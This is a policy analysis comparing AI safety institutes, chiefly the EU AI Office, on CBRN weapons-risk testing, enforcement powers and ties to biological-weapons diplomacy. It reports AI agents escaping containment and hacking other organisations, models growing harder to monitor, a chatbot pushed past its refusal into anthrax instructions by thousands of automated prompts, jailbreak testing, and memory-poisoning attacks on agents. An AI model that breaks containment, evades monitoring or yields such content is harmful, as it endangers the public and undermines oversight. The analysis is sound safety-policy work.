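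The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, commits policymakers, researchers and developers to building a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to include shared standards, tools and methods. To take part, France will have to tell its partners which risks it can test for. If those include CBRN weapons, it will also have to decide whether INESIA or a defence laboratory does the testing.

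## The EU AI Office, a regulator that also evaluates models

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers, test their models and fine companies that refuse. France's institute, by contrast, has to wait for a developer to offer it a model. EU rules also require leading developers to address the risk that their models could help with CBRN weapons. In its first four months with these powers, the Office asked companies mainly about hacking, stolen models and AI agents that had escaped human control. By late November its scientific advisers were only starting to plan their work on weapons.

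### A safety unit in the digital directorate

The Office is part of DG Connect, the digital policy directorate of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's founding decision of January 2024 gave the Office a key role in investigation, testing and enforcement (European Commission, 2024). The Office opened that May under Lucilla Sioli, previously the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024).

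The Office both promotes and regulates AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, only one of them for safety. The others handle robotics, regulation, innovation policy, health, and AI for the good of society. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the European Parliament that the Office had over 140 staff, including more than 40 in the safety unit. In late July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people.

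Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". She did not mention biologists or chemists. Some early recruits had tested models elsewhere. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names Friederike Grosse-Holz, who came from the UK institute, and Jan Brauner, who came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND.

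The unit had no head for its first year and a half. In December 2025 the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had worked on digital policy for two decades (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The post of lead scientific adviser also stayed empty until 2026, when it went to Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise the Office for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise on risks, evaluation methods and which models need the strictest supervision. The panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects a model poses a specific danger in the EU. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on extreme risks.

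Each member state has a representative on the AI Board, an advisory body that helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. The Commission, however, makes the decisions about general-purpose models.

### How the law covers weapons

The AI Act's binding rules for the most advanced models do not mention CBRN weapons by name. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which Article 3 defines broadly. A systemic risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, be able to spread widely through the products built on them, and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can result from the models' wide use or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

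Help with a nerve agent would easily count as a danger to public security. But the link to advanced capabilities matters, because a model that only repeats what anyone can find with a search engine adds little risk.

The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but do not create duties, are more specific. Recital 110 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the possible systemic risks, including the danger that models lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons. It would be hard for a developer to argue that these risks were outside the law's scope, but the recital does not specify how to test for them.

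The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills much of this gap. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model has to assess four risks: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Under the Code, CBRN risks include making it much easier for malicious people to obtain weapons and making an attack much more damaging.

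OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code in 2025, while Meta declined. A company that does not sign must still meet Article 55's requirements and show the Office how it does so. In practice it would struggle to leave out weapons, because *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists CBRN incidents among the risks that developers must address.

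The Code lets developers set their own levels of acceptable risk, so two companies could find that their models give a novice the same help with a toxin and reach different conclusions about whether to release them. The Office can challenge either company's reasoning, but the EU has no common limit on how much help a model may give.

### One model from notification to fine

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model is advanced enough for the strictest rules once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Under Article 52, the company developing the model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The company can argue that the model does not pose systemic risks despite its size, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

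Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, a company that has signed the Code must have a framework for judging and controlling risks. It then works out how an attacker might use the model to make a biological weapon, tests the model and compares the results with the limits in its framework. The Code normally requires independent evaluators to test the model as well. Developers should give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists.

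The company records all this in a model report, which the Office should receive by the time the model goes on sale. In this example, the report concludes that the model gives novices little help with pathogens, but the evaluators tested only the version that refuses dangerous questions.

Under Article 91, the Office can ask for the missing information, such as the test questions and the results from earlier versions. If the company ignores the request, the Commission can send a second, and ignoring the second can lead to a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. An incorrect or misleading answer can also lead to a fine.

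If the answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. An alert from the Scientific Panel can also prompt an evaluation. According to Sorainen's *European legal update* (2026), the Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations on 20 July 2026, including rules on access through an API, which lets outside software query the model. The Office could hire microbiologists to repeat the tests on the version with the fewest safeguards.

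If those tests reveal a serious risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require better safeguards, restrict the model's sale, or have the company withdraw or recall it. A recall would work well for a model that runs only on the company's own servers, but much less well for one that people have already downloaded, because the company cannot delete their copies.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, the maximum is €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the maximum would be €15 million. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's response before imposing a fine, and the company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

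This procedure gives the Office strong powers, but the Office may be too late to use them, because it may first see the weapons tests on the day of release and each later step takes time. A voluntary agreement like Britain's can give testers access weeks earlier.

The Office's powers before release are less certain. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Under the notification rule, the Commission is also expected to hear about a model during training. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototypes before putting them on the market. A developer could use that exception to resist an early weapons test.

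### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could investigate breaches, order changes or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission planned to rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel in the meantime (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so no panel was in place to send alerts for the first ten months.

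The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some of those questions may have concerned weapons tests, which fall under that article. Virkkunen, however, told Euractiv that the main concern was how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing their models.

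Preventing theft also reduces weapons risks, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards and sell it to someone planning an attack. The Commission also asked how much access companies gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety advice and how they monitored use after release. The answers could reveal weaknesses in a company's weapons testing even if the Office did not ask about that testing directly. The Office has many other subjects to cover, and in the same week it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

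Much of the attention went to agents that had broken into other organisations' computers, such as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that developers needed "to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

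The Scientific Panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, and its members contributed to a later round of questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

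The incidents exposed another uncertainty in the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. This matters for weapons risks because a company may discover during internal tests, months before release, that a model can help design a pathogen. If the Act applies only once a model is on the market, the Office might have no right to see that result until then.

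In an open letter to EU leaders in November, three advocacy groups, with support from researchers and two members of the European Parliament, called for the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the strictest duties depend too much on what developers report about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those reports.

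The panel began to consider weapons on 23 November, at its first in-person meeting. Members discussed the scope of their initial work on CBRN risks, cyber risks, manipulation, loss of control and evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission did not announce a test or a deadline.

The Office also gained powers over finished products during the summer. An amendment to the Act gave the Commission sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and for those inside very large online platforms and search engines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google*). It also lets the Commission inspect companies and impose periodic penalties on them. The Office can therefore examine a chatbot's filters as well as the underlying model when it checks safeguards against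 weapons misuse.

Investigations of these products could be slow. Rijo reports that a draft regulation of October 2026 would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart this period, up to a limit of ten years. This timetable may suit a complicated legal case, but a dangerous capability would need a much faster response.

### Contracts for weapons expertise

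The Office expects outside contractors to do some of the testing. In July 2025 the Commission invited bids for up to €9.08 million of technical help with AI safety. It divided the work into six lots, one for CBRN risks. The others covered loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, wider social risks and software for testing agents.

The contractors' tasks include working out how harm could happen, building evaluation tools and monitoring the risk as models improve. The Office can hire people who already know how to design biology evaluations, without opening its own laboratory. The call for bids is firmer evidence of interest in weapons risks than a general statement of concern, because the Commission set money aside for the subject. The €9.08 million covers all six lots, though, so only part of it is for CBRN.

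Even when it relies on contractors, the Office needs enough expertise of its own to judge their work. Few organisations know how to run weapons-risk evaluations, and some may also work for the developers whose models the Office supervises. A contractor that gets much of its income from a developer may hesitate to give the regulator damaging evidence about it.

The Office is considering another way to use outside experts, called "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get the kind of access to a company that employees have. It invited proposals on this in the European Commission's *Call for participants*. The evaluators could work with internal models, staff and documents over a long period, which might reveal weapons risks well before a model is released. The Office plans an online workshop for January 2027 to discuss who should qualify, how much they should see and when a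 company may delay or censor their reports.

The Commission also has weapons-related expertise outside DG Connect. Its Joint Research Centre runs a laboratory in Karlsruhe that works with nuclear materials and supports inspections of civil nuclear plants. The laboratory's scientists could help the Office write nuclear questions or judge a developer's answers, though biology and chemistry would need other specialists.

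### Military uses, secrets and diplomacy

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, so a French defence laboratory could build an AI system to study nerve agents without reporting to the Office. Like the exemption in Korea's law, this exclusion should not stop the Office from testing commercial chatbots, even those that soldiers use.

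Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Under the EU treaties, national security remains each member state's responsibility, and no state has to share information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests. If France's SGDSN learned from a classified test that a popular model could help someone make a chemical weapon, it would not have to warn the Office. It could also give a general warning but withhold the evidence, and the Office would then have to find its own grounds for acting against the developer.

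The Commission can handle classified documents, and its staff can obtain security clearance after national authorities vet them. But a government that shares a secret normally controls who else may see it. The secret is therefore hard to use in an enforcement case, because the company has a right to see and answer the evidence against it. The Office could avoid this problem by repeating a classified test with its own experts and unclassified questions.

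Foreign secrecy laws also limit what the Office can learn. American developers have tested models for nuclear risks with the US Department of Energy, but they cannot lawfully give classified results to the Office. Its power to demand information is therefore weakest on nuclear weapons, where the most useful knowledge is often secret.

Even when the Office can use a finding, it does not represent the EU in talks on weapons. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, does that, and it has been separate from the Commission since it began work in 2011. The service has specialists in disarmament and non-proliferation, and it presents EU positions at meetings of the BWC and the CWC. It is linked to the Commission through the High Representative for foreign policy, who leads the service and is also a vice-president of the Commission.

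The Office has an adviser for international affairs and helps develop international agreements on AI, rather than weapons treaties. According to Uuk, Virkkunen is pursuing global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Those talks could include weapons risks, but the officials who attend them are often not the ones who negotiate on biological or chemical arms.

A finding about a toxin would therefore have to pass from the safety unit through DG Connect to a separate service. The AI Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it collects from developers. The Office could probably tell the diplomats that advanced models had begun helping novices with a particular step, but it would have to be much more careful about naming the model or sharing the tests.

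## Does placement predict attention to weapons risks?

Judging by the public evidence, giving security officials a role in leading an institute does not lead it to do more work on weapons risks. France's institute is the only one of the six that security officials help to lead, and it ties with Singapore's for the least public work on these risks. Korea's, a unit of an electronics laboratory, has the most. But six institutes are a very small sample, and France's has the strongest reasons to keep any work on weapons secret.

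### A scale for public evidence

The six bodies do such different things that simply counting their tests would be misleading. A fairer approach is to record how far each has publicly gone towards finding out whether AI models help with CBRN weapons:

- **0:** nothing public about its work mentions these weapons.
- **1:** a mandate, plan or list of risks names them.
- **2:** the body has assigned staff or money to them.
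- **3:** it has run tests.
- **4:** it has published results, or someone has acted on them.

Each body gets the highest score supported by public evidence of its own work. The French defence centre at Vert-le-Petit may well test AI models, but that would not raise INESIA's score. The steps between scores are uneven, since a ministry can reach 1 by adding a line to a plan, while a score of 3 requires people who can tell a dangerous answer about a pathogen from a harmless one. The scores therefore give only a rough order. They also ignore quality, so a short exam counts as much as a long trial with volunteers.

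The EU's score depends on a contract for work on CBRN risks. The AI Office chose FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, to lead a three-year consortium, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The consortium will work out how attacks could happen, build benchmarks, red-team models and brief the Commission on new developments. One member, SecureBio, will develop the biological evaluations (SecureBio, 2026).

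| Body | Score | Deciding document | Defensible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 3 | Kim Dong-won's article on the six technical evaluators | 2–3 |
| EU | 2 | FAR.AI's announcement of the CBRN contract | 2–3 |
| Japan | 1 | The roadmap in the Cabinet Office's April 2026 paper | 1–2 |
| Canada | 1 | The industry ministry's 2024 briefing note for its minister | 0–1 |
| France | 0 | Launch descriptions by LNE and indiplomacy | 0–1 |
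| Singapore | 0 | The university's 2024 list of the centre's research interests | 0–1 |

A strict reader could lower Korea's score to 2, because the deciding document is a news article that does not name the models the evaluators tested for biological risks. The institute would still get credit for the researchers who work on CBRN test questions. The EU could move up to 3 if the consortium has already begun testing models, which is possible ten months after the announcement.

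Counting the three planned posts for AI security and national security would raise Japan's score to 2. But the officials in those posts could spend all their time on cyberattacks, so 1 seems fairer.

Canada's score of 1 is generous, because the ministry's note warning that AI could help people develop bioweapons was a briefing on AI risks in general and gave the institute no task. The national strategy of June 2026 adds little support for the score. It focuses largely on the economic benefits of adopting AI, as Réseau d'analyse stratégique's *Quels avantages ou risques en matière de sécurité avec l'IA?* (2026) notes, and its passage on national security threats mentions only cyberattacks.

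France is the most important case to get right. INESIA's mission includes "systemic risks", which would justify a score of 1 if the phrase is meant in the AI Act's sense, which covers CBRN weapons. However, Panthéon-Sorbonne's (2026) summary of a talk by Nicolas Roche, the head of the SGDSN, lists INESIA among the responses to hybrid and digital threats such as deepfakes, and puts biological, chemical and radiological threats under a separate heading. The layout of a summary is weak evidence, but it fits the impression that the SGDSN sees INESIA mainly as a defence against digital threats. An INESIA work programme that named chemical or biological risks would be enough to raise the score to 1.

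Singapore could also score 1 if government declarations counted, since it signed the Bletchley declaration. But the other five signed it too, so none of the six could then score 0.

These disagreements do not change the main result. Even if France gets the top of its range and every other body gets the bottom of its own, France still ranks behind Korea and the EU and ties with Japan for third.

### One security body among six

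If security placement leads to more weapons work, France should rank first among the six bodies. If placement had no effect and the order were random, France would still rank first one time in six, or about 17% of the time. Researchers often want a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, so even France ranking first would not have met that standard.

More cases would make it easier to rule out chance, especially if more of them were security-led. With only one security-led institute, there would need to be 20 institutes in total for the probability of it ranking first by chance to fall to 5%. If two of six institutes were security-led, the probability of them taking the top two places by chance would be one in 15, because six institutes form 15 possible pairs. If three of six were security-led, the probability of them taking the top three places by chance would be one in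 20.

France's low score is equally weak evidence. Two of the six bodies scored 0, so if the scores were assigned at random, France would have a one-in-three chance of getting a 0.

Suppose a reader gives the claim about security placement a 50% chance of being true. Suppose also that, if it is true, the security-led body ranks first half the time, since other causes matter too. If France had ranked first, the reader's confidence should have risen to 75%, because that result is three times as likely under the claim as under chance (1/2 against 1/6). France did not rank first, which has a probability of 1/2 under the claim and 5/6 under chance, so confidence should fall, but only to about 38%. The assumption of "half the time" is arbitrary, and confidence would fall further if the assumed share were higher.

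The six bodies are not independent, which weakens the evidence further. They copy one another's methods and run tests together. France also belongs to the EU, so its government may leave some of the testing to the AI Office.

### How secrecy lowers the scores

The scale measures only what is public, so each score is a minimum. This probably lowers France's score the most, because a security body may also act on secret results without telling anyone, which would hide the evidence for a score of 4 as well as a 3.

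The calculation can allow for this. Suppose a security-led body that ranked first had an even chance of hiding it. France would then visibly rank first one time in four if the claim were true, and one time in 12 by chance alone. If France did not visibly rank first, the reader's confidence in the claim would fall only slightly, from 50% to 45%.

Secrecy affects the civilian bodies too. The European Commission's tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act* specifies that the contractors' new evaluation tools will be private to the Commission, so the EU may stay at 2 or 3 in public even if its tests go well. Korea has not made its biological results public.

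An institute can protect dangerous details and still publish some of its findings, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. It shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But its *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a chart of how well successive models write laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology, compared with experts with PhDs. Readers can see from the chart how fast the risk is growing without getting instructions they could misuse.

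### Korea, Britain and the United States

Comparing Korea and Japan tests the claim better than ranking all six, because the two are alike in many other ways. Both governments put their institutes in computing organisations in 2024, both are American allies, and neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. Each institute had about 30 people in early 2026. The main difference in placement is that Japan's defence ministry and National Security Secretariat sit on the council that oversees its institute, while no security body has a formal role in Korea's. If such a role mattered much, Japan should have done more work on weapons risks than Korea. But Korea has run biological tests, while Japan has only included a line about weapons risks in a roadmap.

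Japan's security officials only have seats on a council, a much smaller role than the SGDSN's share of the leadership in France. The comparison is evidence against the idea that some security involvement is enough to make an institute focus on weapons risks, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when security officials are in charge.

The British and American bodies are the other awkward cases, because both would score 4 despite doing most of the relevant work under civilian ministries. The British institute belonged to the science department until July 2026. The Star's account of a visit that May describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The institute reports such weaknesses to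 the developers, who try to fix them. It therefore qualifies for a 4 on two grounds, publishing results and getting companies to act.

CAISI, the US centre, tested GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff wrote a private set of sensitive biological questions and put them to several models, both directly and with publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards). They measured how often each model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese ones. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

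The centre tested how readily the models complied with requests but did not check whether their answers were correct, and a model that complies may still give useless instructions. However, the centre published a biological result about a named model, which none of the six bodies has done.

The British and US bodies are formally civilian, but both have national-security links. The British institute recruits from the intelligence agencies, and its interim director in mid-2026, Adam Beaumont, was formerly a senior AI official at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The US centre's parent agency ran a national-security taskforce with the defence and energy departments. A defender of the claim could argue that the two bodies are therefore civilian in name only. This is a fair point, but it changes the claim from one about who supervises an institute to one about who works there and with whom.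 The revised claim makes France hard to explain, because ANSSI has plenty of security staff. It would have to be about weapons specialists in particular, and institutes with weapons specialists do more work on weapons almost by definition.

### Money, law, allies and developers

At first, budget looks like a poor explanation for the scores. According to Kim Dong-won, the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon's office put the British budget at about 121.6 billion won, Japan's at more than 80 billion, the American one at 23.2 billion and Korea's at 8.9 billion. (The American figure is about $16 million, more than the $10 million that The Star gives.) Of the four institutes, Japan's has the second-largest budget but the lowest score.

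But most of Japan's money is new, and tests take time to build. With the 380 million yen it had before, Japan would have the smallest budget of the four, and the budgets would follow the same order as the scores, with Britain and the United States first, then Korea, then Japan. With two bodies tied at the top, chance would produce that match one time in 12. Placement could not have fit the scores this well even if France had come first. But the match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it depends on choosing the older Japanese figure after seeing the scores.

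Canada doesn't fit the pattern, because its original budget is slightly larger than Korea's. Staff numbers don't predict the order either, since Korea's six evaluators have publicly gone further than an EU safety unit of 36. An institute can apparently begin testing for weapons risks with few staff and little money. Money matters more for the scale of the tests. The US centre ran GLM-5.2 on rented servers with some of Nvidia's most advanced processors, and the British institute has priority access to £1.5 billion of national computing resources, while Korea's institute has five servers.

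The AI Act is the most convincing explanation for the EU's score. The Commission sought bids for CBRN work before developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, as MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported. A digital directorate would have had little reason to buy such expertise without a law to enforce.

A legal duty to assess biological risks does not guarantee useful tests. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report these risks, and that their different methods make the results hard to compare. GovAI is a subcontractor in the CBRN consortium, so it has some interest in more demanding evaluations. Legal duties also cannot explain how much attention the institutes in Korea, Britain and the United States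 give to weapons risks, because no law specifically requires them to test for these risks.

Help from an ally explains Korea's attention to weapons risks better than placement does. The US State Department supported two meetings on CBRN risks between Korea's institute and American laboratories. Alliance alone does not explain these meetings. The United States has signed memoranda on industry standards and other matters with both Japan and Korea, according to Japan's Cabinet Office, but only Korea's institute has announced such meetings. The Americans may have chosen Korea because its institute was already interested in weapons. The institute has not said when its biological tests began, so it is unclear whether they came before the meetings.

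Specialist contractors may matter as well. SecureBio won an American contract for biological evaluations before the EU chose it, so part of the Commerce Department and a regulator in Brussels have paid the same organisation for the same kind of expertise, despite their very different placements.

An institute gets earlier access to models when leading developers are based in its country. Five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, take part in the US centre's pre-release tests, according to Money Today. That helps to explain why the United States is at the top. But France scores 0 despite having Mistral, and Korea scores 3 without a frontier developer.

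A lack of access to models also doesn't explain why France, Canada and Singapore have published no evidence of testing any model for weapons risks. If they had the servers and the biologists, they could download and test an open model, as the US centre did with GLM-5.2.

### The turn towards cyber risks

In 2026 many institutes and governments turned their attention to hacking. In April Britain's AI Security Institute found that two models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began, it later reported. In June the leaders of the Five Eyes countries warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). When the White House met AI companies in August, the pre-release tests they discussed were for cyberattack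 capabilities.

The institutes' publications show the same emphasis. In its report on GLM-5.2, the US centre, CAISI, tested both what the model could do in a cyberattack and whether its safeguards would stop it. For biology, CAISI tested only the safeguards. Its assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, describes in detail how far the model got in attacking software. CAISI found Kimi K3 more capable than GLM-5.2.

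Korea's institute published results on seven models in October, and these too concerned attacks on AI agents. When testers planted false information in an agent's long-term memory, the agent did what the attacker wanted 91.2% of the time on average, according to Edaily's *AI 해킹 막을 모델 없다…잘못된 정보 심자 91.2%가 공격자 뜻대로* (2026). Korea's institute has the highest score of the six, but the figures it has published are on risks other than weapons.

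A change that affected every institute cannot by itself explain why they differ, but it could affect security-led bodies more strongly because cyber agencies already employ people who can test for attacks. This may have happened in France. The events of 2026 cannot be the original cause, because the government had built INESIA around ANSSI more than a year earlier, but those events gave little reason to add weapons specialists.

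The shift toward cyber work is a weaker explanation for why Japan's large new budget has not raised its score. The first spending list dealt mainly with Japanese-language output, AI agents and robots, so there is little sign that cyber work displaced work on weapons.

An institute can work on both risks. The British one works on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. It can cover all of these partly because it has more than 100 technical staff. An institute with six evaluators has to leave some of them out.

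### Two official comparisons

In its paper on strengthening Japan's institute, the Cabinet Office sorted the world's institutes into three types. The British and American governments build their own ability to evaluate models, to gain a technical advantage and avoid surprises. The EU type, which includes France, relies on law and market rules. Institutes in Singapore, Canada and Korea use open-source software and the research community to produce practical guidance. Officials wanted Japan to combine the best of all three.

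This grouping is based on how institutes work and reflects almost nothing about who steers them. It lists France in brackets after the EU, as if the French institute were an extension of the AI Act, and omits the SGDSN's role. The British and American type does match the highest scores, but that is partly circular, because a body that can evaluate models is more likely to have run weapons tests. The research-based type is much less informative, because its members score 0, 1 and 3. A reader relying on the grouping would wrongly expect Korea to resemble Canada.

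The earlier study by Araujo and colleagues grouped Japan's institute with those of Britain and the United States because of their formal similarities. Those similarities were again a poor guide to work on weapons risks, where Japan's institute has turned out very different from the other two. By 2026 Japan's own government no longer placed it in the same category as them.

In August 2026, Money Today asked Korea's science ministry about the lack of pre-release testing. The ministry replied that very few public bodies had evaluated commercial models and published the results. It claimed that Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States, and that Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had never done so. Korea had published its evaluation of Kakao's Kanana.

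The claim about Britain is wrong unless the ministry was using a very narrow definition. The same article describes a British report on an OpenAI model that completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. The British institute had also published findings on Anthropic's Mythos within six days of the model's announcement. The ministry was more justified in calling such cases exceptional, but the US centre had released its assessment of GLM-5.2 only a month earlier.

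The claim is more plausible for the other countries. Singapore comes closest to being an exception because of its joint report with Korea on AI agents, but ZDNet Korea noted that the report did not name the models.

Even if the ministry is right about these countries, its comparison is a poor measure of attention to weapons. The Kanana evaluation covered general safety benchmarks, while Korea's score of 3 comes from biological tests whose results the institute has not released. A count of published evaluations would therefore omit the work that puts Korea ahead. France's count would also be the same whether INESIA had never tested a model for weapons risks or had classified every result.

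## Do the institutes reach diplomatic delegations?

None of the six institutes has a public routine for sending its findings to the diplomats who negotiate on weapons. Their governments and the EU sent 49 people to the BWC's annual meeting in December 2025, and the participant list identified none of them as institute staff. Japan's foreign ministry sits on its institute's council, and Korea's institute has met American diplomats, but there is no public evidence that test results have reached a treaty meeting through either connection.

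### Four kinds of tie

A foreign ministry may have a seat on an institute's steering group, which lets diplomats hear about the work and suggest tests. But the ministry may send an official who deals with digital policy and rarely talks to the disarmament department. Joint events bring institute staff together with people who work on weapons treaties, though often only once. Institute staff can also advise or join a delegation, so that someone who has run the tests can answer questions at the meeting.

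The fourth kind, a standing channel, is a rule about who receives a finding, how soon and in how much detail. It is the most useful because it doesn't depend on personal contacts. Suppose an institute learns in September that a new model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen, and the next BWC session is in December. With a standing channel, the foreign ministry would hear in September, in time to change its position. An adviser who only joined the delegation might not mention the result until December, after ministries had agreed what to say.

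The table shows the public evidence for each kind.

| Body | Foreign-ministry seat | Joint event | Staff advising or on a delegation | Standing channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, on the council | None found | None found | Partial: the institute reports to the council |
| Korea | None found | Two, with the US State Department | None found | None found |
| Canada | None found | None found | None found | None found |
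| Singapore | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| France | None found | None found | None found, but an SGDSN adviser attends | None found |
| EU | None found | None found | None found | None found |

Japan comes closest to having a standing channel, but its institute's reports to the council cover all its work, and the institute has not announced any weapons findings to include in them. The EU's AI Office will get regular briefings from its CBRN contractors, but the EU's diplomats work for a separate service. Canada will receive sensitive British reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so they may not reach the officials who handle the BWC.

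These results give little support to the claim that placement predicts ties to diplomats. Japan's seat in the steering group is part of its institute's placement, so it can't count as evidence that placement leads to ties. Korea's meetings resulted more from American support than from its science ministry. Canada, Singapore and the EU all lack visible ties, though their arrangements are very different.

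France offers the best support for the claim. The SGDSN helps lead the French institute, houses the office that coordinates non-proliferation policy, and sends an adviser to BWC meetings, so a finding could reach the French delegation through a single organisation. But the French institute has published no weapons findings. Korea's institute has tested models for biological risks, but it has no visible route to the Korean delegation.

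### The delegates at two BWC meetings

The United Nations' *Provisional list of participants* (2025) lists the names and employers of participants in the BWC's Meeting of States Parties, scheduled for 15 to 17 December 2025 in Geneva. Canada's three delegates and Japan's seven all worked for their foreign ministries or diplomatic missions. Singapore sent three diplomats and two defence ministry officials who work on international security and emerging technologies. Most of the EU's nine representatives came from its Geneva delegation, and none came from the AI Office.

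France sent 12 people, including three from the armed forces ministry and one from the SGDSN. None came from the four bodies that make up its institute. Korea's delegation of 13 was the largest of the six. Four worked for the disease control agency, one was a weapons verification officer, and others came from the trade ministry, a university and the biotechnology industry. Korea made room for outside experts but brought nobody from the science ministry, ETRI or the institute.

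Technical specialists often attend these meetings. India, Sweden and Portugal sent people from defence laboratories, so an AI evaluator would not have looked out of place.

The BWC's Working Group, which discusses ways to strengthen the treaty, had met earlier, from 11 to 22 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *List of participants* (2025), Canada, France, Japan, Korea and Singapore sent 29 people in total, and again none were institute staff. The SGDSN adviser attended both meetings.

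Britain and the United States sent no institute staff to the December meeting either, although their institutes have done the most public work on weapons risks. Britain's 12 delegates did include a biological adviser from the defence ministry's science laboratory, which has worked with the UK institute. Two of the 17 Americans came from the Department of Energy, a partner of the US centre. Both delegations could have learned about AI tests from these members.

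The main weakness of searching participant lists is that an institute can brief its foreign ministry before a meeting, or answer a question by telephone during one, without sending anyone to Geneva. The search also covers only two meetings. CBW Events, a project that follows the treaty, has a catalogue titled *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group plus associated Meetings of States Parties*, which includes separate participant lists for the Working Group's sessions in February and August 2026. Institute staff may have attended those sessions.

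Institutes' findings could also reach delegations through working papers. States submit these in their own names, as Iran did in April 2026 with a paper on attacks against medical and biological facilities. A government could therefore use an institute's results without crediting the institute.

Even an institute expert in the room in December would have had little chance to speak. *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (CBW Events, 2025) describes how Russia raised procedural objections and the chair opened and closed the meeting on the first day. Russia had made the same objections, about how observers may take part, in the previous two years. These objections have limited every annual meeting since 2022 to little more than the formal decisions needed for the following year (CBW Events, 2025). The Working Group's sessions last one or two weeks and are a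 much better place to present evidence.

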